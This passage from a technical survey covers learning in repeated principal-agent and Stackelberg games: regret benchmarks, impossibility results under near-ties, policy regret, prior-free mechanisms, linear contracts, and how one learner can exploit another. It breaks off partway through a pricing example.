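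The minimum payment now has to account for the agent's future earnings. Let Q(s, a) be the total that the agent expects to earn if it takes action a in state s and then does what is best for itself. The minimum payment for a is the highest Q in state s minus Q(s, a). An action that earns the agent little immediately may still need only a small payment if it leads to a state where the agent can earn a lot.

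Over an episode, the minimum payments add up on average to what the agent gives up by not acting purely in its own interest, so the principal's best plan is the one with the highest joint total, as in the bandit game.

Helou's mechanism has the same two phases as BELGIC. The principal first searches for the minimum payment for every action in every state, using batches of episodes. It then subtracts the estimated payments from its own rewards and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns how to act when actions affect later states. The theorem gives welfare regret of order

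T^α + T^γ + T^κ

up to logarithms. Here α sets the length of the batches, κ describes the agent's regret, and γ describes the regret of the principal's learning algorithm. All three are below 1, so welfare regret is sublinear.

One assumption is that every state comes up about T^α times in each batch. This is demanding because the agent controls which states the pair reaches, and a good learner will stop visiting states it finds unprofitable. The principal then can't measure the agent's preferences in those states.

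The assumption about the agent's regret also needs correcting. As written, it measures regret against the policy that would be best without payments. An agent that ignored every payment and followed that policy would have no regret, yet the principal could never influence it. The proof needs regret to be measured against the best response to the payments on offer, as it is in Scheid and colleagues' work.

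Even with this correction, the proof doesn't support the stated rate. Helou's principal adds no margin in the second phase, so the agent may lose almost nothing by refusing an offer, and its low regret doesn't limit how often it refuses. The rate also leaves out the losses from small errors in the payments, which can lead the principal to choose a slightly worse plan throughout the second phase. A margin like BELGIC's would limit the refusals but would probably give a higher bound.

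Helou simulates a much simpler scheme. An agent moving along a line towards a goal can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly, or take a detour that reduces existing pollution. Its only aim is to reach the goal quickly, and it learns by trial and error with occasional random actions. Without payments, it nearly always goes fast. When the principal pays a fixed subsidy for the detour, the agent takes it more often, average welfare rises and less pollution remains at the end of an episode. Helou set the subsidy in advance to compensate the agent for taking the detour, so only the agent learns in this simulation.

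## What can both sides be guaranteed when no payments are possible?

Donahue and colleagues prove that when the leader cannot pay the follower, no pair of learning algorithms can guarantee both players their Stackelberg payoffs. They also show that both players can get close to a weaker benchmark, with regret of order T^(2/3).

One example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot for help with similar tasks. The person leads by choosing a prompt, and the chatbot follows by choosing a style of response. Over time, the person learns which prompts work, and the chatbot learns from the conversation what suits this person. Their rewards can differ, for example if the chatbot's training favours social norms that the person does not share. In another example, a recommender system leads by showing a selection of items, and the user follows by picking one. The system may be rewarded for engagement,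 which is not the same as the user's welfare.

The human leads in one example and follows in the other, so Donahue and colleagues want low regret for both players. They judge a pair of algorithms by the larger of the two players' regrets.

In each round, the leader picks an action a, and the follower sees it and picks a response b. Each player then receives its own reward, which averages between 0 and 1 and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Neither sees the other's reward. The leader sees the follower's response in the weakly decentralised version of the game but not in the strongly decentralised version, perhaps because neither player can interpret the other's actions.

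### Near-ties put the Stackelberg values out of reach

The proof uses two games that differ in a single number. Here they are for T = 10,000 rounds, with the leader's average reward first in each cell:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 0.6, 0.001 | 0.2, and either 0 or 0.002 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain number is 0, the follower's best response to a1 is b1. In this case, which we call the b1 game, the leader should play a1, which gives the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.001. If the number is 0.002, the follower's best response to a1 is b2. In this b2 game, a1 would give the leader only 0.2, so the leader should play a2, which gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6.

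The players cannot tell which game they are in. Even if they spent all 10,000 rounds on a1 and b2, the follower's average reward would have a standard error of 0.01, five times the difference they need to detect. They must therefore behave nearly the same way in both games.

Suppose the leader and follower play a1 and b1 in a share x of the rounds. In the b1 game, the leader loses at least 0.1 in each of the remaining rounds. In the b2 game, the follower loses 0.599 in each round of a1 and b1. The leader's regret in the b1 game is therefore at least 1,000 if x = 0, and the follower's regret in the b2 game is 5,990 if x = 1. The best compromise is x ≈ 1/7, which still leaves one player with a regret of about 860 in one of the games.

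The formal bound is lower because behaviour can differ slightly between the games. With these numbers, it guarantees that one player loses at least 122. In a longer game the players could detect a difference of 0.002, but a smaller difference would still be too hard to detect. If the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the loss grows in proportion to T.

Better communication would not help, because the proof also covers a central planner that controls both players and sees both rewards. The planner could meet the guarantee for either player alone by running an ordinary bandit algorithm on that player's rewards, but it could not meet it for both. Payments would avoid the problem, because the leader could make b1 the better response to a1 in both games by paying slightly more than 0.001.

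The result concerns the worst game for a given number of rounds, T. In a fixed game, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that a leader can bring any no-regret follower to the Stackelberg outcome. If the leader keeps playing its Stackelberg action, the follower faces the same problem every round and ends up choosing the best response in almost all of them. The two results are compatible because in a fixed game the near-tie stays the same size as T grows, and the leader already knows which action to repeat.

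### A benchmark that allows for small errors

Since the Stackelberg values are too demanding, Donahue and colleagues define "γ-tolerant" benchmarks, which allow for errors of up to γ by the other player. Let B(a, ε) be the set of responses to a that are within ε of the best one for the follower. The leader's benchmark is

β₁ = min over ε ≤ γ of { max over a of [ min over b in B(a, ε) of v₁(a, b) ] + ε }

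where v₁ is the leader's average reward. For each ε, the leader chooses its best action on the assumption that the follower picks whichever acceptable response is worst for the leader. The added ε is a penalty, so that allowing for larger errors does not automatically lower the benchmark.

For the follower's benchmark, let A(ε) be the set of leader actions that might still be worth playing. An action belongs to this set if its best case, over the responses in B(a, ε), comes within ε of the payoff the leader can secure. With v₂ as the follower's average reward, the benchmark is

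β₂ = min over ε ≤ γ of { min over a in A(ε) of [ max over b of v₂(a, b) ] + ε }

At ε = 0, both formulas give the Stackelberg values. At ε = 0.001, both responses to a1 are acceptable in either game. The leader can then count on only 0.2 from a1, so it does better with the 0.5 from a2, and adding ε gives 0.501. But a1 might still bring it 0.6, so a1 stays in A(ε). A follower facing a1 can get at most 0.001 in the b1 game and 0.002 in the b2 game, which becomes 0.002 and 0.003 after adding ε. Each benchmark is the smaller of the values at ε = 0 and ε = 0.001, provided that γ is at least 0.001:

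| | Stackelberg values (leader, follower) | Tolerant benchmarks (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| b1 game | 0.6, 0.001 | 0.501, 0.001 |
| b2 game | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.003 |

The conflict is gone, because the players get 0.5 and 0.6 if they choose a2 and b1 in every round. The only shortfall is then 0.001 a round for the leader in the b1 game.

### Why the leader should wait

Standard algorithms can fail even with the tolerant benchmarks. In the earlier example where both players explore and then commit, the follower's exploration made the leader's worse action, a2, look better than a1, with averages of about 0.45 and 0.4.

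The tolerant benchmarks in that game equal the Stackelberg values, 0.6 and 0.4, because the follower's responses to a1 are far apart. The leader's average for a1 has an even chance of falling below 0.4, and its average for a2 has an even chance of exceeding 0.45. The leader therefore commits to a2 with probability at least a quarter. If it does, both players lose at least 0.1 in every later round, so both have linear regret. More exploration by the leader makes this worse if the follower is still exploring, because more accurate averages make the leader more likely to commit to a2.

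To fix this, the leader can try its actions while the follower explores, and discard those observations before it starts learning. By then the follower has settled on b1, so the leader correctly sees 0.6 for a1 and 0.5 for a2.

The main algorithm, ExploreThenUCB, works this way:

1. The leader plays each of its actions E times, where E is of order T^(2/3), and discards the rewards.
2. It runs UCB on its own actions for the rest of the game, using only the new rewards.

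The follower can use any algorithm that, once the leader has played an action E times, always responds to that action with a choice close to the best one, with an error of order T^(−1/3). Explore-then-commit and successive elimination can both meet this condition. Donahue and colleagues do not expect UCB to meet it, because UCB offers no guarantee about each individual choice late in the game.

Both players then provably have regret of order T^(2/3) against the tolerant benchmarks, apart from a logarithmic factor and a factor for the number of actions. Waiting for E rounds adds regret of up to order E but reduces the follower's later errors to about 1/√E per round. The benchmark allows for errors of this size but adds them as a penalty, so they contribute about T/√E to the regret in total. The two contributions balance when E is about T^(2/3).

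The wait is a substantial part of a short game. If each player has two actions and the constant in the formula for E is 1, the leader discards about 1,540 of 10,000 rounds, or 15%. In a million-round game, it discards about 38,000, or 4%.

### Why T^(2/3) is the best possible rate

The lower bound again uses a pair of games that are hard to tell apart. For a million rounds, they look like this:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
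|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 0.51, 0.01 | 0, and either 0 or 0.02 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0.5, 0.03 | 0.5, 0.03 |

The tolerant benchmarks are 0.51 for the leader and 0.01 for the follower if the uncertain number is 0, and 0.5 and 0.03 if it is 0.02. The players can find out which game they are in only by trying a1 with b2, which earns the leader nothing. After 10,000 tries, the standard error is 0.01, just small enough to detect a difference of 0.02, and the leader has lost about 5,100.

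The alternative is to leave the number unknown. The follower then loses 0.02 in each round of a1 and b1 if the number is 0.02, and the leader loses at least 0.01 in every other round if the number is 0. Even the best split of the rounds leaves one player about 6,700 short in one of the games. Both losses are of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 here.

A lone bandit player avoids this loss because it can drop a plainly bad arm without measuring it precisely. Here the players need a precise estimate for a pair of actions that is terrible for the leader, because that estimate determines how the follower should respond to a1. The bound also applies to a central planner. The only remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is that only the upper bound grows with the number of leader actions.

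### Two ways back to √T

Regret of order √T is possible if the players agree on which outcomes are meaningfully different. Donahue and colleagues use a number L to measure this agreement. For every two outcomes, they divide the difference in one player's average rewards by the difference in the other's, and L is the largest such ratio. It is 1 if the players have identical rewards. In the b1 and b2 games it is 400, because the two responses to a1 differ by 0.4 for the leader and 0.001 for the follower.

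When L is small, a small mistake by the follower can do the leader only limited harm, so the leader doesn't have to wait. It runs a version of UCB with wider margins of error, set using an upper bound on L. Relative to the original Stackelberg values, the leader's regret is then of order L√T and the follower's is of order L²√T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. With L = 400 and 10,000 rounds, however, L√T is 40,000, which is more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is of no use in the near-tie games. Donahue and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce near-ties by letting users express their preferences in more detail.

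The other option is to weaken the benchmarks again, so that each player's benchmark also allows for that player's own errors. Both players can then achieve regret of order √T even when L is unlimited. But the proof requires the leader to see the follower's responses and the follower to use a particular elimination algorithm. In both near-tie games, the leader's benchmark is only 0.201 a round, although the leader could get 0.5 by playing a2.

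### What a player can lose without having regret

The tolerant benchmarks also do not count some large losses. Suppose the leader uses ExploreThenUCB in the b2 game and the follower uses explore-then-commit. The follower's data on its two responses to a1 are almost pure noise, so it settles on b1 about half the time. When it does, the leader gets 0.6 from a1 and keeps playing it, which leaves the follower with 0.001 a round. If the follower settles on b2 instead, the leader moves to a2 and the follower gets 0.6.

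A mistake that directly lowers the follower's payoff by 0.001 therefore lowers it by another 0.598 through the leader's reaction. If the players chose a1 and b1 for 10,000 rounds, the follower's regret would be 5,990 against its Stackelberg payoff but only 20 against its tolerant benchmark. In a game like this, the T^(2/3) guarantee gives the follower almost no protection.

A heavier penalty for errors makes the benchmark more demanding. If the penalty is √ε instead of ε, the follower's benchmark in the b2 game rises from 0.003 to about 0.034, but the regret bound rises from T^(2/3) to T^(4/5). In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, raising γ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the follower's benchmark from 0.2 to 0.15, even though the rewards are far enough apart for the players to distinguish them in a long game.

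*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) weakens the leader's benchmark differently, by comparing the leader's strategy only with similar ones. The leader loses nothing from this in security games, where it divides guards among several targets, because a strategy that is the best among similar ones earns as much as the best strategy overall.

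### One algorithm for both players

Central control does give both sides sublinear regret if the agent's benchmark is different. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, study a game of T episodes, each with several steps, in which the players' actions affect the next state. At each step, the agent reports its private observations and the principal recommends an action. Neither player knows the transition probabilities, but both see the full history after each step.

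A single algorithm first has the players explore, then estimates the probabilities and computes a policy for the remaining episodes. Near-ties are a problem here too, because a tiny estimation error can change which recommendations the agent would want to follow. Gan and colleagues therefore allow policies under which the agent could gain a small amount, δ, by lying or disobeying, and assume that it won't do so for that little. Exploration takes about 1/δ² episodes, and estimation errors add about δ of regret in each later episode. Choosing δ to balance the two gives both players regret of order T^(2/3) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

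This does not contradict the impossibility result, because Gan and colleagues measure the agent's regret only against its best response to the principal's current policy. In the b2 game, a follower that obeyed a recommendation to answer a1 with b1 would lose 0.001 a round by this measure, but 0.599 relative to its Stackelberg payoff. Low regret means the agent has little reason to disobey, even if the policy is bad for it. The guarantee does not cover an agent that manipulates its reports.

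### Players with the same goal

The difficulty disappears when both players receive the same reward. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a wireless network in which a primary user chooses its share of the radio resources and a secondary user then tries not to interfere.

The leader does not see the follower's action, so it cannot tell whether a low reward came from its own bad choice or from a bad response to a good one. The leader can therefore run UCB with a wider margin of error that includes the follower's possible average regret on each leader action. If the follower has B responses, this part of the margin shrinks like √(B/n) after n plays of that action, instead of √(1/n). With four responses, it takes four times as many plays to reach the same width, which gives the follower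 time to find the best response before the leader gives up on the action.

Kao and colleagues prove that the pair's regret over T rounds is of order √(ABT), up to logarithmic factors, where A and B are the numbers of leader and follower actions. A single player choosing among all AB pairs of actions would have the same rate. If the best pair is clearly better than the rest, regret grows only like log T. The follower's errors reduce both players' rewards by the same amount, so options that are nearly tied for one player are nearly tied for the other.

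### A follower that forecasts the leader

Even if the players have less information than in Donahue and colleagues' game, the leader need not lose out. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) considers a follower that responds before seeing the leader's action. The leader can randomise between its actions, and the follower forecasts the probability of each and chooses the best response to that forecast.

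The forecasts must be calibrated. For example, if the forecasts that lead the follower to choose b1 give a1 an average probability of 70%, the leader must have played a1 in about 70% of those rounds. The same must hold for every other response, and over every long stretch of the game.

With such a follower, the leader's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value in the long run. We can see this by grouping the rounds by the follower's response. In each group, that response is a best response to the average forecast, so a leader that played exactly as forecast would earn at most the Stackelberg value. Calibration means that the leader's average play is close to this forecast, so its average payoff is close to what it would earn by playing as forecast.

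The leader can also reach the Stackelberg value without knowing the follower's payoffs at the start. It experiments until it finds a nearly optimal strategy for which small forecasting errors would not change the follower's response, then repeats that strategy. The guaranteed convergence is very slow. Apart from a logarithm, the slowest term in the bound shrinks like T^(−1/14), so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds.

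Randomising makes a large difference in the b2 game. Suppose the leader plays a1 with probability 99% and a2 otherwise. A follower that cannot see the leader's action expects about 0.007 from b1 and 0.006 from b2, so it chooses b1. The leader then earns 0.599, almost as much as in the b1 game, so the near-tie hardly affects the leader. The follower gets only 0.007 instead of the 0.6 it would receive if the leader played a2, and the guarantee from Haghtalab and colleagues does not prevent this.

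### What the leader needs to know about the follower

When followers already know their best responses, the leader can often keep its regret below order T^(2/3). *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the leader's regret from order T^(2/3) to √T in games where the players' circumstances change from round to round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also achieves √T, up to logarithmic factors, with several followers of different types. The leader in that paper sees only the followers' actions, but it knows what each type wants and has to learn only how common the types are.

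If the leader doesn't know what the follower types want, seeing their actions may not be enough to find a good strategy quickly. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) constructs games in which only a tiny range of leader strategies earns anything and all the others produce the same observations, so the leader may have to search about 2^64 ranges when the payoffs are 32-bit numbers. If the leader learns the follower's type after each round, regret of order √T becomes possible again.

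A follower can reveal its payoffs through the way it learns. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a leader that knows something about the follower's learning rule. The leader first infers the follower's payoffs from its behaviour, then commits to a strategy that allows for unfavourable responses when the follower is nearly indifferent. If the follower's regret is of order f(T), the leader's regret is of order √(T × f(T)), which is essentially the best possible. When the follower's regret is of order √T, the leader's is of order T^(3/4), the same rate that Scheid and colleagues found for a principal that can pay.

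These rates are all for the worst case. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies the average case and finds that a leader that starts out uninformed can learn effectively in most games, even against a fully informed follower that thinks ahead.

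## How should a principal measure regret when the agent adapts to its policy?

A principal should measure policy regret, which is how much more it would have earned with another policy if the agent had learned under that policy from the start. Ordinary regret is misleading here because it holds the agent's past experience fixed.

Suppose an employer can pay a salesperson a flat wage or a commission. With the flat wage, the employer earns 0.4 a round. With the commission, the salesperson spends the first 100 rounds learning which customers are worth calling. The employer earns 0.3 a round during that time and 0.6 a round afterward.

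An employer that pays the flat wage for 10,000 rounds earns 4,000, or 0.4 per round. Ordinary regret compares each round with a one-off switch to the commission in that round. The switch would earn only 0.3 because the salesperson would have no experience of commission, so the employer has no ordinary regret. But paying the commission from the start would have earned 100 × 0.3 + 9,900 × 0.6 = 5,970, so the employer's policy regret is 1,970.

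As a formula:

Policy regret(T) = max over p of E[sum over t of V(a′(t), p, y(t)) − V(a(t), p(t), y(t))]

Here V is the principal's payoff, p(t) is its policy in round t, a(t) is the agent's action, and y(t) is the state of the world, such as market conditions. The action a′(t) is what the agent would have done in round t if the principal had used policy p in every round.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defined this measure and proved that no algorithm can keep it sublinear against every opponent. The proof uses an opponent that reacts only to the player's first action. If the player starts with one particular action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. A player that chooses that action first with probability 1/2 loses about 5,000 on average over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero,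 because a different action in any round would not have reduced that round's loss.

The player can do better if the opponent remembers only the last few rounds. The player repeats each action for a batch of rounds and judges the action by the batch average, so only the start of each batch reflects what the player did before it. Combined with an ordinary bandit algorithm, this gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). In a million-round game, the batches are about 100 rounds long. The result does not cover an agent that keeps running averages, because such an agent never completely forgets. Later work, including *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), relies on the opponent's self-interest instead.

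### A repeated game without a common prior

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops the usual economic assumption that the principal and agent share a common prior, meaning that both know the probability of each state of the world. The states can come in any order, and both players see each state at the end of its round.

Their main example is a drug company (the principal) that needs a regulator (the agent) to approve its drugs. For each drug, the company designs a clinical trial that produces a recommendation to approve or reject. The regulator knows the design, sees the recommendation and decides whether to approve the drug. The regulator earns 1 for approving a good drug or rejecting a bad one, and the company earns 1 for every approval. Both sides then learn whether the drug was good, even if the regulator rejected it.

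If both know that a third of drugs are good, the company's options include:

| Trial design | Bad drugs it recommends | Drugs the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends everything | All | None |
| Fully accurate | None | 1/3 |
| Best for the company | Half | 2/3 |

With the last design, half of the recommended drugs are good, which is just enough for the regulator to follow the recommendations.

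Without a prior, the company wants to do nearly as well as it would have with the best single design in hindsight. Unlike the principals in earlier sections, it knows the agent's payoff for every action in every state, but not which states will come up or how the regulator learns.

### Why low ordinary regret is not enough

Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee the company sublinear policy regret, even if the regulator always has low ordinary regret. This is because the regulator may know more than it needs to and use that knowledge selectively.

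Suppose 49% of drugs are good. The company can get about 98% approved by recommending all the good drugs and almost as many bad ones, as long as the regulator follows the recommendations. But this regulator can also tell good drugs from bad, whether through skill or luck. Divide the possible trial designs into two groups, each containing a nearly optimal one. The regulator's behaviour for the rest of the game depends on the first round:

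| | First design from group 1 | First design from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First drug is good | Follows recommendations, approves 98% | Uses its own knowledge, approves 49% |
| First drug is bad | Uses its own knowledge, approves 49% | Follows recommendations, approves 98% |

The company must choose its first design before it learns whether the first drug is good. Whichever group it picks from, a design from the other group might have earned 0.49 more per drug. Choosing at random only halves the expected loss.

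The regulator has no ordinary regret in any of the four cases, because it either does about as well as the best fixed rule for responding to recommendations or gets every decision right. If the sequence of drugs differs from the one it expected, it can switch to a standard learning algorithm, which keeps its regret low on every other sequence.

Excluding agents that beat every fixed rule does not help. Camara and colleagues construct another regulator that uses its knowledge to help itself in some rounds and hurt itself in others, so that its regret is exactly zero. They compare the problem to giving a tortoise and a hare an hour to cover a mile. The tortoise has to hurry, but the hare can run in circles and still finish on time, so it needs a tighter deadline.

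### Counterfactual internal regret

Camara and colleagues tighten the agent's benchmark by comparing its actions with a rule h that can use more information:

Agent's regret = max over h of the sum over t of U(h(context), p(t), y(t)) − U(a(t), p(t), y(t))

U is the agent's payoff. The context is whatever the rule may use to choose an action:

| Kind of regret | Context |
|---|---|
| External | The principal's current policy |
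| Internal | The current policy and the agent's own action |
| Counterfactual internal | The current policy, the agent's own action, and the actions it would have taken in that round if the principal had used each fixed policy throughout |

The last kind, counterfactual internal regret, treats anything that the agent's behaviour would reveal under one policy as information the agent also has under the others. In the drug example, a regulator that follows the recommendations is right about only 51% of drugs, but it would have been right every time if the company had started with a design from the other group. Its counterfactual internal regret is therefore about 0.49 per drug. To keep this regret low, the regulator must use its knowledge consistently, whichever trial it faces.

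The principal's mechanism also depends only on past states, not on the agent's past actions, so the agent can't get a better offer tomorrow by refusing a good one today. It therefore has no reason to fake its preferences. The principal can ignore the agent's actions because it already knows the agent's payoffs and sees the states.

### How forecasts replace the prior

In each round, the principal does the following:

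1. It forecasts the probability of each state. The algorithm keeps the forecasts calibrated, which is possible for any sequence of states.
2. It treats the forecast as a common prior and allows for an agent that may lose up to ε through poor choices. It picks the policy with the best worst-case payoff against such an agent.
3. It observes the state and updates the forecasting algorithm.

For an agent that knows little more than the principal, Camara and colleagues prove a bound of roughly this form, ignoring constants:

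Policy regret per round ≤ C(ε) + (R + F)/ε + S + M₁(R + F + S) + M₂

C(ε) is how much the principal gives up by planning for an agent that may lose ε. R is the agent's counterfactual internal regret per round, with the principal's forecast added to the context. F is the forecasting error, and S is the maximum amount by which the agent can outperform the best rule based on public information. A larger ε increases C(ε) but makes the principal less vulnerable to R and F.

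M₁ and M₂ come from the alignment assumption, under which the agent's use of private information worth x to it can change the principal's payoff by at most M₁x + M₂. The assumption fails if the agent can hurt the principal without lowering its own payoff. In one of Camara and colleagues' examples, the agent's payoff is always zero, while the principal gains 1 if the agent's action matches the state and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that knows the state could choose the wrong action every time and have no regret.

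If the agent may know much more than the principal, the bound no longer tends to zero. In the drug example, the company's safest option is then a fully accurate trial. If a third of drugs are good, such a trial gets a third of all drugs approved instead of two thirds.

In the drug example, C(ε) is of order √ε, not proportional to ε as Camara and colleagues say, so the bound still tends to zero, but more slowly. The reason is that the company has to choose between leaving the regulator a larger margin and risking more refusals, as in the game with payments. Suppose a third of drugs are good and ε is 0.01. By their formula, the company should recommend 48.5% of the bad drugs, but the regulator could then reject every drug and lose only 0.01 per drug, which is within its allowance. The company does better to recommend only about 38% of the bad drugs, which guarantees approval for about 51% of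 all drugs.

The bound shrinks slowly even when C(ε) is proportional to ε and the agent has no regret or private information. The principal has to round its forecasts to a grid. With n states and the best choice of grid and ε, the bound shrinks like T^(−1/(8n)). Halving it takes 65,536 times as many rounds with two states, and 2^80 times as many with ten.

### Forecasts that need to be right less often

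The number of states matters so much because calibration requires the principal to be right on average for every possible forecast. If probabilities are in whole percentages, there are 101 possible forecasts with two states and more than 4 trillion with ten.

*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) avoids this by grouping forecasts according to the decisions they lead to. The principal's forecasts need to be right on average only over the rounds in which they lead it to choose a particular policy and expect a particular action, plus a few similar groups of rounds. With 10 policies and 5 actions, there are 50 such combinations, however many states there are. The forecasting error then grows only in proportion to the number of states, apart from logarithmic factors.

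Their principal also recommends the action that would be best for the agent if the forecast were correct. The agent can ignore the recommendation, but it must satisfy two conditions:

- **No contextual swap regret:** among the rounds with the same policy and recommendation, the agent has low swap regret.
- **No secret information:** among those rounds, the agent's actions look almost independent of the state, as measured by both players' payoffs.

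Both conditions must hold for the actual game and for the games in which the principal uses a single policy throughout. An agent satisfies them if it always follows the recommendations or if it best responds to a common prior. The first condition is weaker than the corresponding condition on counterfactual internal regret, because swap regret does not depend on the actions the agent would have taken under other policies.

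### Paying a little more to avoid near-ties

Collina and colleagues also show how to handle some games without requiring alignment. The principal looks for a stable policy, under which every alternative to the agent's best action is either clearly worse for the agent or almost as good for the principal.

This works for linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. Suppose working produces 0.9 on average and costs the agent 0.2, while shirking produces 0.4 and costs nothing. With a 40% share, the agent earns 0.16 either way, but the principal gets 0.54 if the agent works and 0.24 if it shirks. If the principal raises the share to 44%, the agent earns 0.02 more by working than by shirking, and the principal gets 0.504. The principal gives up 0.036 to avoid the risk of losing 0.30.

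The principal can always find a stable contract by slightly raising the agent's share. When the K actions all have different costs, at most K − 1 values of the share make the agent indifferent between its best options, so a slightly higher share avoids them. Raising the share never makes the agent prefer a less valuable action. If the share reaches 100%, the principal earns nothing whatever the agent does.

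For linear contracts, Collina and colleagues prove that policy regret per round is of order T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem gives a better bound, of order T^(−1/5), if the principal sets both the stability margin and the spacing between possible shares to order T^(−1/5). Halving the bound then takes 32 times as many rounds instead of 256. For persuasion problems with two states, such as the drug example, they also prove a bound of order T^(−1/10) without assuming alignment.

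### Does alignment assume away the hard cases?

Alignment excludes games in which the agent can seriously harm the principal while losing almost nothing itself. In these games, the principal can infer the least from low regret about what the agent will do. Such near-ties in the agent's payoffs also cause linear regret in Donahue and colleagues' game, where rewards are random with fixed averages, so the problem does not arise only when any sequence of states is allowed.

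Camara and colleagues have a partial answer. If the principal publishes its forecasts and the agent best responds to them, the agent's behaviour meets the paper's conditions and the regret bound holds without alignment. But the principal can't make the agent trust the forecasts.

Collina and colleagues compare alignment to the standard assumption that an agent breaks exact ties in the principal's favour. For games without stable policies, they still assume alignment, but only for the actual sequence of states and the agent's actual algorithm, whereas Camara and colleagues require it for every possible prior. The weaker assumption may hold when Camara and colleagues' version fails, though the principal can't check it in advance.

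The objection has a good answer for linear contracts, because the principal can remove near-ties cheaply. This isn't possible in every game. Collina and colleagues give an example with two contracts and two actions in which no nearly optimal contract is stable. They also acknowledge that alignment rules out the kinds of examples they use to prove their impossibility results.

Even with linear contracts, the principal needs the agent to have no secret information. Otherwise, an agent with low contextual swap regret can cause the principal linear policy regret by switching between two ways of playing that are equally good for the agent but not for the principal. The agent can do this without outperforming the best rule based on the principal's policies and recommendations. The principal can't confirm from data that the agent has no secret information, because that depends on what the agent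 would have done under policies the principal never used.

Another limitation is that both sides must see the state. If an employee shirks and the project fails, the employer may never learn whether hard work would have saved it. Camara and colleagues say that a principal that sees only its own payoffs would need to respond to the agent's behaviour. The agent could then have good reasons to accept regret now in return for better offers later, so the researchers call for a new theory of how agents behave in such games.

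### Choosing among several agents

Competition can give agents a reason to behave well without an alignment assumption. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) studies a college endowment that picks one of k fund managers each round or puts its money in an index fund. The managers think ahead and may have mistaken beliefs about the market. The endowment sees only the returns it receives, not the managers' effort or the state of the market.

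The endowment offers every manager the same contract and chooses between them with a monotone bandit algorithm, under which a higher return in one round never lowers a manager's chance of selection in later rounds. If a manager works less hard than its pay for the current round justifies, it loses money in that round and may be selected less often later. Collina and colleagues prove that managers work at least as hard as they would if they were guaranteed the contract for the whole game.

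A bound on ordinary regret therefore also gives a bound on policy regret here. If the endowment does nearly as well as the best manager actually did, it also does nearly as well as it would have by giving any one manager a guaranteed contract. Policy regret is at most of order √k × T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. With four managers, a million rounds and returns between −1 and 1, the bound is about 0.14 per round.

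This result assumes that the managers are in equilibrium, so none can gain by changing its strategy alone, given its beliefs. It also assumes that their strategies depend on past market conditions but not on each other's past actions, which excludes threats and collusion. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists, but the managers may not play it. The proof also assumes that more effort raises the expected return and that costs rise at least in proportion to effort.

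Another problem with linear contracts is that they can require the agent to pay the principal. If a manager gets 10% of the returns above those of the index fund and falls 5 million dollars behind it, the manager owes the endowment 500,000 dollars. Under limited liability, the manager never has to make such payments.

The endowment can instead keep a running total for each manager of the payments due in both directions, and settle at the end. If the endowment owes the manager money, it pays, and otherwise it forgives the debt. But a manager deep in debt has little to lose from bad results.

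The endowment can prevent large debts by using a monotone algorithm with low swap regret. If one manager had done much worse than the index fund overall, the endowment could have gained a lot by replacing that manager with the fund in every round, so its swap regret would be high. If its swap regret is at most 1,000 and managers receive a 10% share, no manager's expected total pay under the linear contract is below −100. The original equilibrium then remains an approximate equilibrium with the tab, and the endowment's policy regret is sublinear.

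A practical drawback of the tab, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge, is that successful managers get nothing until the end of the game. The endowment could pay them earlier if its algorithm had low swap regret over every final stretch of the game, not just the whole game. Algorithms with this property exist, but Collina and colleagues did not know of one that is also monotone.

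## Can one side exploit the way the other learns?

Either side can exploit the way the other learns. A principal can earn far more than the Stackelberg value from an agent that chooses actions by their total past payoffs, and an agent that knows the principal's payoffs can train the principal to make worse choices. Low ordinary regret does not protect the learner in either case. An agent without private information can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low, and a principal facing an impatient agent can do so by reacting slowly to the agent's actions.

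The best-known targets are mean-based learners, which track the total each action would have earned over the rounds so far. If an action's total is more than γT below the best one, the learner takes that action with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ tends to zero as T grows. Standard algorithms of this kind include multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total, and EXP3, a version for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took.

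### Luring a buyer, then overcharging

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round. The item's value to the buyer changes at random. In one example, it is 1/4 in half of the rounds on average, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The best fixed price then earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round.

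The seller can do better by letting the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. The buyer sees the price only after bidding, and it keeps separate totals for each value:

- When the value is 1, the buyer never pays more than the item is worth, so it bids 1 throughout.
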